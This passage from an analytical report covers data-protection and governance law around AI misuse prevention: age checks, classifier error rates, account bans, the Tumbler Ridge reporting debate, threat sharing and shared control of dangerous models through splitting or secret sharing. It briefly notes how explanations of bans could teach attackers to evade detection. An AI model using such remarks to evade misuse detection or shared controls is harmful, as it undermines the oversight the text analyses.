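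The difficulty is that a check affects everyone. If 50,000 of a service's million users are children, it must collect some data from the 950,000 adults to exclude the children. That may well be justified for a chatbot that discusses sex and self-harm, provided that the check reveals little. The Italian regulator ordered a screen that asks for a date of birth rather than a passport, and a waiting period to stop children from immediately trying another date.

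Luka's age check still had flaws in April 2025. Children could register with a false date of birth and later enter the real one in their profile without losing access. The 24-hour wait didn't work in a private browser window. The regulator ordered Luka to fix these problems, and a court challenge was pending when the regulator published its decision. Luka had filed no defence to the formal charges, so nobody had yet properly tested the minimisation argument.

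OpenAI's case ended differently. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that the Italian regulator announced a €15 million fine over ChatGPT in December 2024. The missing age checks were one of five grounds, along with an unreported data breach, the lack of an established legal basis for training, an inadequate privacy notice, and the failure to run an information campaign the regulator had ordered.

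The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong regulator had made it. When a company's processing affects several EU countries, the regulator in the country of its main or only EU establishment takes the lead. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian regulator opened formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its EU establishment.

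The Italian regulator argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before the lead regulator changed. The Tribunale di Roma disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless a final decision already exists. The Italian decision came almost nine months after the change, so the court did not consider whether ChatGPT should have had age checks.

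The Replika decision doesn't have the same obvious flaw. Luka claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands but gave the regulator no company name or documents.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that the Irish regulator will take up the unresolved complaints against OpenAI. That process could be slow. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that critics have long faulted the regulator for slow enforcement against technology companies. Meanwhile, OpenAI has begun to estimate ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as when they are active. Adults whom it mistakes for teenagers can correct the error with a selfie. This approach spares most adults a document check but requires OpenAI to profile every user.

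### The EDPB's principles

The Irish regulator helped to prepare the European Data Protection Board's position on age checks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Age checks ‘must protect children’s data’* (2025), so that position gives some indication of the regulator's likely approach. The Board's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) sets out ten principles for age assurance, which covers verifying a person's age, estimating it, and asking for it.

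The principles require checks to be effective and as unintrusive as possible. A company that checked every user's age for content suitable for everybody would fail the necessity test. By the same logic, a provider should not require a passport for harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe. But the EDPB has serious doubts about relying on people to state their own age where the risk is high, which counts against Replika's screen. Users need an alternative if they lack a suitable document or phone, and a way to challenge mistakes.

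A check must not give the company a new way to identify, locate or track people. The EDPB suggests a third party could verify the user's age and give them a token, so that the service learns only whether they are over or under the limit. It expects security breaches as more companies introduce checks, and says that keeping no record of the data after a successful check can be a valuable safeguard.

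That advice works better for age limits than for stopping repeat attackers. A provider needs to confirm only once that a customer is an adult, but to recognise someone it banned last month, it needs a record to compare with the new customer.

### A passport or a proof

Suppose a provider restricts a biology research model to adults with a research licence. One applicant, Claire, could upload her passport, a selfie and a copy of her licence. The provider or its vendor would then have her full name, date and place of birth, nationality, document number and an image of her face, although it wanted to know only whether she was an adult and had a licence.

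She could instead use a digital wallet, an app that holds signed statements about her. EU law requires every member state to offer one by late December 2026, and using it is voluntary. In simplified form, one common method works like this:

1. A government office that already knows Claire's age lists facts about her, including her name, her date of birth and "over 18".
2. It adds a different random number to each fact, calculates a hash of each pair and signs the list of hashes. The list also names a key that only her phone holds.
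3. The provider asks for "over 18" and sends a fresh random number.
4. The phone returns the signed list, the fact "over 18" and the random number that belongs to that fact. It also signs the provider's number with its own key, to show that nobody has copied the list from her phone.
5. The provider hashes the fact with its random number, finds the result in the list and checks both signatures.

The random numbers keep the other facts hidden. Without them, a date of birth would be even easier to guess than a hashed account number, since there are only about 40,000 possible dates.

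If Claire shows the same signed list to two companies, they can still compare copies and see that she is the same person. The EDPB recommends considering two remedies. The government office can issue a batch of single-use lists, or the phone can produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the provider that a valid signed statement exists without revealing anything else about it.

A research licence is harder to confirm than age. Governments have records of people's ages, but somebody has to decide who counts as a licensed researcher and sign the statement, and for much research no such licence exists. Members of a small group also have less privacy. If only 40 people in France may work with a certain pathogen, "licensed researcher" and a network address in Lyon could be enough to identify Claire.

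| | Passport scan and selfie | Wallet proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider or vendor learns | Name, birth details, nationality, document number, face | "Over 18" or "licensed researcher", and who signed it |
| Is Article 9 involved? | Yes, if software compares the faces | Usually not, if any face check stays on the phone |
| What a thief could take | Documents usable for fraud | Very little |
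| Can it link two accounts? | Yes, if a record remains | No, if each proof is for a single use |
| Can it support sanctions screening? | Yes, for individuals | No |
| Does it expose a stolen login? | Only if the provider repeats the check | Only if the provider repeats it and the thief lacks the phone |

For Claire's application, the proof is clearly better on data protection grounds. A provider that accepted the proof would find it hard to explain why it also needed her passport, unless it needed the passport for another purpose.

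A provider may well have a reason to ask for more than proof that a customer is over 18. An adult attacker could open ten accounts with ten valid proofs that don't show they came from the same person, then open another whenever the provider closed one. Sanctions screening compares names and birth dates with official lists, which change, so proof of being over 18 isn't enough. Export rules may also require a provider to know a user's nationality or who owns a company. A digital identity wallet can disclose a name or nationality too, but the more it discloses, the more of the passport's data the provider receives.

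Cryptography offers a compromise for linking accounts. Claire's phone could calculate a code from a secret in her credential and the provider's name. She would get the same code every time she applied to that provider and a different one elsewhere. The provider could ban the code without learning her name, and two providers could not use their codes to match her across their lists. The code would still be personal data, because the provider would use it to single her out. For a ban to work, she would also have to be limited to one code per provider. The EU wallet lets people create pseudonyms, but someone who can create several can come back under a new one.

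Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently accepts digital IDs for its identity check. Refusing them makes sense for a picture of a driving licence on a phone screen, which is easy to fake, but not for a signed proof that a computer can verify. From late 2027, banks and companies in several other regulated sectors will have to accept the EU wallet wherever they must use strong authentication. The law doesn't name AI providers, but if they choose to accept the wallet, they may not refuse pseudonyms unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user. A provider that wants real names for its own security reasons could therefore be less free to require them with the wallet than it is now with passports.

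## What may follow a flag: blocking accounts and telling others

Customers who pass every identity check can still set off a provider's misuse detector, and most of those who do will have done nothing wrong. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests in a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces 95 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct.

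The classifier in this invented example is accurate, but malicious requests are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. For half the flags to be right, the provider would have to cut false alarms to about one in 100,000 harmless requests while still catching the same 95 malicious ones. If people checked the flags instead, 10,000 flags at three minutes each would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. A second classifier with the same error rates would leave about 90 correct flags and 10 wrong ones if the two classifiers' errors were unrelated. They probably wouldn't be, because both would tend to flag authorised security tests, which resemble break-ins.

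False flags also accumulate. If errors are random, a developer who sends 100 harmless requests a day, or 3,000 in 30 days, has a 95% chance of having at least one flagged. A provider that closed accounts after a single flag would soon lose most of its busiest customers.

A wrong flag does little harm if nobody acts on it. The law pays more attention once the provider refuses service or reports someone.

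### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person contest the decision, give their side and have a human intervene. If the decision uses special category data, the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

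The Court of Justice read the word "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA replied that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise nobody could have given the applicant a useful explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

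Adding a human reviewer doesn't always take a decision outside Article 22. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and argued that its staff had examined each case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualifications the reviewers had.

### Refusing an answer, switching models and closing an account

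Refusing one request will rarely affect anyone significantly. If the classifier wrongly blocks a question about a bug, the developer can rephrase it or search the web. Occasionally sending a request to a weaker model does even less harm. A lasting downgrade is more serious for a freelance programmer who has paid for the best model, particularly if the provider doesn't disclose it.

Without the account, that programmer could lose clients, so Article 22 probably applies if software alone decides to close it. The article probably doesn't apply to someone who used the model for recipes. The software firm has no rights under Article 22 because it is a company, but an individual developer who loses access might have them.

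The contract exception allows the provider to automate some decisions. Nobody could review 10,000 flags a day fast enough to stop an attack in progress, which is a good argument for automatically suspending an account for a few hours. This hardly supports automatic permanent closure, because far fewer cases reach that stage and a person can read them. Recital 71 mentions automated decisions that prevent fraud or keep a service secure, but only where a law expressly authorises them, and the AI Act doesn't expressly authorise them for misuse detection. The contract exception is not enough if the decision relies on diagnoses in the hospital's letters.

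Designs that withhold text from the provider make genuine review harder. An employee who sees only a safety signal has nothing to check it against, so a court could call that review symbolic too. An innocent customer can appeal by disclosing its own records, but a law firm may not be free to do so.

*SCHUFA* could also affect safety signals that a provider sends to its customers. If the hospital suspends a doctor mainly because of a signal that reads "cyber intrusion, high", the provider may have made an automated decision about the doctor, even though only the hospital can suspend anyone. The hospital can prevent this by checking its login records and talking to the doctor before it decides whether to suspend them.

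### How much to explain

Doctors, programmers and attackers who lose access will all want to know why. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could follow it. The Court suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result.

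A rejected loan applicant benefits from learning that a higher income would have been enough for approval. The same kind of explanation could teach an attacker to evade detection, for instance by revealing that the same requests, spread over twice as many days, would have stayed below the threshold.

The Court requires a company that wants to protect trade secrets to show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then resolves this conflict by weighing the interests in that case. A provider could reasonably ask for the same treatment for its detection methods. But it shouldn't expect a blanket exemption, because the Amsterdam court rejected Uber's trade secrecy argument as disproportionate to the harm of losing work without an explanation.

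How much a provider needs to withhold depends on what attackers can find out anyway. If a classifier blocks requests immediately, attackers can reword a request until it gets through, so explaining a single refusal reveals little. How the provider links accounts is harder for them to test. A provider could therefore tell a banned user which rule it applied, which dates and types of data it considered, and how to appeal, while disclosing the thresholds and the linking method only to the regulator. If the reason was a login from an unusual country, saying so helps a user whose password was stolen more than it helps the thief.

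### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. Police said about 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. Giansante (2026) writes in an opinion article, *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, that the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian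 police. OpenAI decided that they did not show credible and imminent planning, and only banned the account.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found her second account only after her name became public, and then gave that account to the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted it after the shooting, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

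Canadian privacy law allowed OpenAI to make a report if it believed that someone was in danger. Department of Justice Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), the federal privacy law for companies, generally requires consent. But it lets a company use information without consent to deal with an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, and disclose it without consent to a person who needs it because of the emergency. A company may also approach the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that someone has committed or is about to commit.

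These exceptions less clearly covered what OpenAI knew in June 2025. Its reviewers saw no imminent plan, which makes it harder to call the situation an emergency. If they had agreed with their more worried colleagues, they could have made the report. In the letter, O'Leary mentions users' privacy as a reason for caution, but explains the decision by OpenAI's own threshold and does not argue that the law prevented a referral.

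OpenAI has since lowered that threshold. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and the company can refer a user even if they have not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

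The work with outside experts had begun several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. The letter does not mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. OpenAI could have done such a review only if it still had the flagged conversations, which is one of the better arguments for keeping some of them longer than 30 days.

### What Canada proposed afterwards

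The Logic reported that ministers called OpenAI to Ottawa and threatened to legislate through bills on privacy and online harms if it did not change its practices. Both bills were introduced in June 2026. In that form, neither expressly requires an AI company to report a dangerous user to the police.

The first is Canada's Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (2026). If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. This wouldn't require the operator to tell anyone who the user is. Operators would also have to submit a safety plan that describes their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and states how many notifications they made. The public version of the plan could not describe the circumstances of individual notifications, and no version could contain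 personal information. The government could later add measures for such emergencies by regulation, possibly including a duty to report.

The second, Bill C-36, would replace the federal privacy law for companies. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, calls it the third attempt at this reform in six years. Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) keeps the emergency exception and the exception for offences. A company that uses the emergency exception must tell the person in writing without delay, if they are alive. The exception for offences has no such requirement, so a provider that doesn't want to warn a suspect before the police arrive has a reason to prefer it. But it requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence, which may be hard to establish from a violent story.

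The bills don't settle the main disagreement, which is whether companies should have a legal duty to report. Giansante wants such a duty and notes that banks must report suspected money laundering and that health professionals also have reporting duties. Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for openness about companies' practices instead. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told a conference that disclosure with "appropriate thresholds" could prevent imminent harm and still protect privacy, according to Global News.

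Others worry that companies will become an arm of the police. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asked how far companies should have to work for the state. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will treat even the duty to describe their criteria as encouragement to hand over private chats.

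The error rates support some of this caution. If the provider in the invented example passed every flag to the police, the police would receive about 106 reports for each real one, and some of the false ones would bring armed officers to an innocent person's door. Tumbler Ridge is a harder case because human reviewers had already examined the account and some staff wanted to report it. A duty to report that began only after human review would produce far fewer mistakes, but it might discourage companies from reviewing accounts at all unless the law also required review.

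Two legal disputes may reveal more about what OpenAI knew. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old girl, sued the company in March. British Columbia's privacy regulator, the OIPC, is investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Until those disputes end, the public record of the June 2025 review depends heavily on the company's own account.

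### Emergency disclosure in three legal systems

American and EU law also let a provider warn the authorities about a danger to life, but neither imposes a general duty to do so.

| | Canada | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Emergency exception in the federal privacy law | Stored Communications Act | GDPR, through vital or legitimate interests |
| Danger | A threat to life, health or security | A good-faith belief in a danger of death or serious physical injury that requires disclosure without delay | A threat to someone's life, or a possible crime or threat to public security |
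| Recipient | Anyone who needs the information | A government body | Normally the competent authority |
| Notice to the person | In writing, without delay | Not required | General information about recipients, with exceptions |
| Duty to report | No general duty | No general duty | For hosting services, and under some national criminal laws |

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications and storage companies may reveal about their users. Courts have not settled how it applies to conversations with an AI model. If it doesn't apply, a provider is mostly free to disclose those conversations, subject to its own privacy promises and to sectoral laws such as HIPAA.

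When a user is a teenager, whether the law allows a disclosure can depend on who receives it. Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who is having suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. The Canadian exception could cover a call to the parents, but the American one covers only disclosures to government bodies. If the Act applies, OpenAI would need another legal ground for calling the parents, such as consent given when the family set up the account.

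In the EU, a provider can rely on the vital interests of the people under threat. Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security in an individual case is a legitimate interest. This is easier to reconcile with *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* than it looks, because Meta wanted to justify collecting data for law enforcement in general, not reporting one person it had come across.

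A report that mentions the user's depression is harder to justify. Article 9 has its own exception for vital interests, but it applies only if the user is physically or legally unable to consent. An adult planning a shooting is able to consent, though they would presumably refuse, so this exception does not apply. The provider should therefore report the threat and whatever the police need to find the person, and leave out the diagnosis unless another exception applies.

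Some providers may have a duty to report. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, although the case is stronger for one that stores conversations and lets users publish links to them. German and French criminal law also punish people who learn of certain serious planned crimes and fail to report them, but an unread flag in a database probably does not count as knowledge.

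### When a company searches for the government

In the United States, a provider that works too closely with the police could harm the prosecution's case. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* that a company becomes a government agent if it searches primarily to assist the government. The Fourth Amendment then applies to its search, and a court may exclude the evidence.

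The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a company's search counts as a government search, so the lower courts have written their own. Some ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Others ask, among other things, whether the government compelled the search. Courts have usually found that the companies were not acting for the government. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose for looking for child abuse images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the court held that Google's duty to report images it knew about did not oblige it to search for them.

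Lu applies these cases to cloud companies that rent out computing power. These companies measure how much computing power their customers use, but there is no public evidence that they examine what customers are training. If a new law made them inspect training data, perhaps by decrypting it, they would struggle to argue that they were doing so for their own reasons. Reporting how much computing power a customer uses, or a dangerous project the company already knows about, would carry less risk.

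An AI provider is in a better position, because it already scans prompts to protect its product and enforce its terms. That could change if officials helped decide what it looks for. OpenAI has promised to work with the Canadian government on its referral criteria. Under a similar arrangement in the United States, a defendant could argue that the government had taken part in the search. Section 8 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms provides comparable protection. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary.

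Without a warrant, American police may not search further than a company did in its own lawful search. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police may open files without one when only software has examined them. Two courts, including the one that decided *Wilson*, ruled against the officers. Two others allowed the searches, and in *Miller* the court relied on a finding that Google's matching of known images was reliable. A provider could hardly claim such reliability for a misuse classifier whose flags are right less than 1% of the time, so human review matters even more for reports based on those flags.

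### Telling regulators

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for an initial report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for any other incident covered by the definition.

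A break-in that the provider stopped in time would probably not meet this definition. If the break-in succeeded and shut down a hospital, the provider would have to describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's role. It could do most of this without personal data, by calling the attacker "the user" and summarising the prompts.

Article 73 will impose similar duties on developers of high-risk systems once those rules apply. If the French hospital's triage system contributed to a serious injury, a report that included the date and the hospital's name might identify the patient. The developer's legal obligation to report would give it a legal basis for including the data, but data minimisation would still require it to leave out details the regulator did not need.

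The GDPR may require a separate report of the stolen login. If the attacker could read the developers' saved prompts, including pasted customer records, the software firm has suffered a personal data breach. The firm must normally notify its data protection regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the provider acts as the firm's processor, the GDPR also requires it to inform the firm without undue delay.

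### Telling victims and other developers

The provider may also want to warn the company being targeted. It can do this with little or no personal data, for example by saying that someone has been looking for flaws in the company's remote login server and describing the flaw. The company can usually repair the flaw without knowing who the attacker is.

Other developers can use the same kind of information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

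| Information | Is it personal data? | Can a provider share it with other developers? |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak method, described in general terms | No | Yes |
| The number of attempts and the models they worked on | Not normally | Yes |
| A hash of a malicious program | Usually not | Yes |
| Full prompts from an attack | Often, since they may name the target's staff | After removing names and other identifying details |
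| The address of a server that the attacker rented | Yes, if the provider or recipient can realistically trace the renter | With a legal basis and a time limit |
| The attacker's name, email address or account code | Yes, if it singles out a person | Only with a legal basis, and Article 10 may require a specific law |

The items at the top of the table help other developers repair their models, and most of them remain useful after the attacker changes names. A rival developer that knows the attack method can look for it in its own traffic without learning who used it elsewhere. The items at the bottom help exclude a particular person, which raises the same problems as shared lists of banned customers.

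Server addresses fall in between. They help defenders most in the first hours or days, because attackers soon move to new ones. The EU's NIS2 directive provides for companies to exchange information about cyber threats voluntarily, and its recitals state that this may involve network and email addresses. Congress took a similar approach in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that shared signs of an attack but required them first to remove personal information they knew was not directly related to it.

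A provider that shares an IP address should record where it came from and when it expires, and tell recipients if it turns out to be wrong. Several customers may use the same address. For example, a hospital whose doctors all reach the internet through one address could lose access to every provider because of a single infected laptop.

Canada's Bill C-36 would allow more sharing of names. A company could give personal information to another organisation without consent if this is reasonable for investigating an offence or a breach of an agreement, and if asking for consent would compromise the investigation. A provider could use that clause to ask a rival whether the same attacker had an account there.

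## Control of one model shared among several parties

Shared model governance is meant to prevent a company from misusing its own model. Sharing warnings helps companies keep attackers out but doesn't address this risk. Suppose the French hospital, a Canadian university and the American provider build a biology research model together, partly from patient records. The model could help someone design a pathogen, so the partners agree that none of them should be able to use, change or release it alone.

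Parties that share control of a model can enforce their agreement technically, by dividing the model or its key, or legally, through a contract, a trustee or a right of veto. A contract is cheap and can provide for changing circumstances, but a partner with a full copy of the weights could break it in minutes. A technical division is harder to break, but it can block an urgent repair as effectively as it blocks a reckless release.

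### Splitting a network between its layers

A neural network processes its input in layers, each working on the numbers that the previous layer produced. The hospital could hold the first third of the layers, the university the middle third and the provider the rest. To answer a question, each partner would run its own layers and pass the resulting numbers, called activations, to the next partner.

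*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic et al., 2018) proposed dividing a model among several parties so that each holds only part of it. The known alternatives, homomorphic encryption and joint computation on secret shares, were too slow for training large networks. Splitting is fast, but a dishonest partner could train a replacement for the part it lacks. Martic and colleagues defined the model completion problem as finding how much training it takes to recover the original performance, given part of the trained model and either all the training data or a simulator of the environment it learned in. If recovery takes almost no training, splitting offers no protection, but if it takes about as much as the original training did, the partner gains nothing from the parts it holds.

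They tested this with image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and with software agents trained to play Atari games and move around 3D environments. They removed part of each network and measured how much training was needed to replace it.

The game-playing agents were harder to rebuild from partial weights than the image classifiers. An attacker rebuilding a classifier has all the labelled photographs. An agent produces its training data by playing, and an attacker rebuilding one has the game but no recordings of the trained agent. The type and position of the missing weights in the network mattered more than their number, so three partners with equal shares of the weights may not be equally protected.

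Suppose the biology model cost €100 million to train, and someone could rebuild a missing part for €40 million. That cost would probably deter the university, but a rival company or a government might pay it because it is 60% less than the cost of training the whole model. Any estimate of the rebuilding cost depends on which attacks researchers have tried, and somebody could find a cheaper one.

### Larger split models

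Researchers have since trained much larger models in pieces. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe an 8.6-billion-parameter language model that their company, Pluralis Research, divided into seven stages. Over 40 days, volunteers connected 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics processors, and each machine held only one stage. The system was 63% as efficient as a conventional data centre. Pluralis went on to test an upgraded version with a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026, according to its page *What is Agora?*

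The volunteers never held the whole model, but Pluralis could have assembled it. Only Pluralis ran the first and last stages. Its machines also averaged the weights within each stage and saved the copies from which new volunteers started. In a snapshot of its live dashboard, Pluralis was supplying 92% of the computing power. The run shows that splitting a model works at this scale, but the parties did not have equal control.

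A volunteer could also leave and rejoin under new names to collect different stages. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by changing the stages so that old ones don't fit new ones. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 3 and the next by 10, so together they multiply by 30. The system doubles the 3 and halves the 10. The new stages, 6 and 5, still multiply by 30, but someone who combines the old 3 with the new 5 multiplies by 15. The real system uses large random matrices instead of a factor of two, and discards them after each change.

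Long and colleagues tested the method in simulations on a single machine. With a one-billion-parameter model, a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60% of the computation needed to train one from scratch. The method assumes that most participants are honest.

They also acknowledge that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect or disable them. This rules out some safety evaluations and could help people run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. For the biology model, the partners would need a way to combine the parts for testing under agreed conditions.

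Splitting the layers doesn't keep the data secret either. Companies already split models between a customer and a server so that customers with modest hardware can adapt large models to their own work, a practice that *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews. But a server that knows its part of the model can recover the customer's original text from the activations it receives, according to *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). That paper's remedy protects the hospital's letters by disguising the activations, but it leaves the server with a complete model at the end, so control is no longer shared.

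### Federated training

In federated training, each partner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the others only the changes to the weights. A hospital's patient records, for example, stay in the hospital, although the weight changes can still reveal some of what the records contain. Every partner normally has the whole model, so any of them can use it without the others.

Parties can train a model together without sharing control of it. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet by exchanging compressed updates, the largest such run at the time. Its developers then published the weights under an open licence, so anyone can use or change the model.

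*PC-MoE* (2025) lets partners share a model while each keeps its own data and part of the model's weights. A small program sends each piece of text to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts. Each partner holds its own experts and uses the others' when needed, so no partner has the full model. A partner that withdraws takes its experts with it, which gives it some bargaining power even without a formal veto.

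### Sharing a secret

Secret sharing gives each partner a number that by itself reveals nothing about the secret. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of the three partners can combine their numbers to recover it. A dealer picks a random number, here 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

1. At x = 1 the line gives 10, which goes to the hospital. At x = 2 it gives 13, for the university, and at x = 3 it gives 16, for the provider. The dealer then deletes the line.
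2. The hospital and the university compare shares. The line rises by 3 between 10 and 13, so at x = 0 it must be 10 − 3 = 7.
3. The hospital and the provider can do the same. The line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, which again gives 7. The university and the provider get 13 − 2 × 3 = 7.
4. The hospital alone learns nothing. Its 10 fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 10, a secret of 9 with a slope of 1, and every other secret from 0 to 16 with some other slope.

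The same method works for larger groups. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) gives the general rule that a curve of degree t needs t + 1 shares, so a scheme that requires three of five shares uses a quadratic curve.

The easiest way to share control of a model is to encrypt its weights and split the key among the partners. But once two partners combine their shares of the key, whoever decrypts the weights can copy them. To prevent this, the partners could have a secure enclave combine the shares and run the model, if they trust the hardware.

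The partners could also split every weight into shares and compute on those shares without ever combining them. A second secret, 5, on the line 5 + 9x, has the shares 14, 6 and 15. If each partner adds its two shares, the results are 7, 2 and 14, and any two of them recover 12, the sum of 7 and 5, without anyone having to reveal either secret. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder because the partners have to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of these multiplications.

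The delay is still prohibitive for long answers. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security methods, reports that PUMA, the first such system tested on a seven-billion-parameter model, needed about five minutes per token, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 hours. Smaller models are more practical. *FuseFSS* (2026) processes 128 tokens with BERT-large, an older and much smaller model, in about three seconds on two servers. The previous best system took four. The FuseFSS servers exchange 2.4 gigabytes per run and need 37 gigabytes of key material prepared in advance.

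### Contracts, trustees and vetoes

The partners will need a contract whichever method they choose. It should specify who may approve a new use, who pays for repairs, and what happens if one partner goes bankrupt or buys another. If the provider took over the university's laboratory, it would have two of the three shares and could use the model without the third partner and without breaking any encryption.

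The parties could also appoint a trustee, such as a non-profit organisation, to hold a share and refuse dangerous requests. A trustee with no stake in selling the model may be more willing to refuse than a partner with a product to launch. But the trustee needs the expertise to judge requests, and judging them could make it responsible for the processing under data protection law.

### Responsible without seeing the data

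Article 26 of the GDPR applies when two or more controllers jointly decide why and how to process personal data. If three partners agree to train a model on patient records, they are clearly joint controllers for that training. After training, their roles depend on who decides each use of the model, and on whether the prompts or the weights are personal data.

A partner can be jointly responsible for processing personal data it never sees. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company had a fan page on Facebook. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company only anonymous statistics. The Court of Justice held that the company was a joint controller because it had helped determine the processing by setting up the page and choosing criteria for the statistics. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes the Court as saying that, for jointly responsible parties, the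 law does not "require each of them to have access to the personal data concerned".

A month later the Court applied this reasoning to the Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland, whose members took notes about people they visited while preaching. The community organised and encouraged the preaching and was a joint controller with those members, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-25/17* (2018). According to the passages reproduced by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2018), an organisation may be a controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and so takes part in determining the purposes and means.

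The closest precedent for a safety trustee is *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024). IAB Europe, an advertising industry association, wrote rules for how its members should record people's choices about targeted adverts. It was a joint controller for that recording even though it had no direct access to the data. But its responsibility did not automatically extend to what websites and apps later did with those choices.

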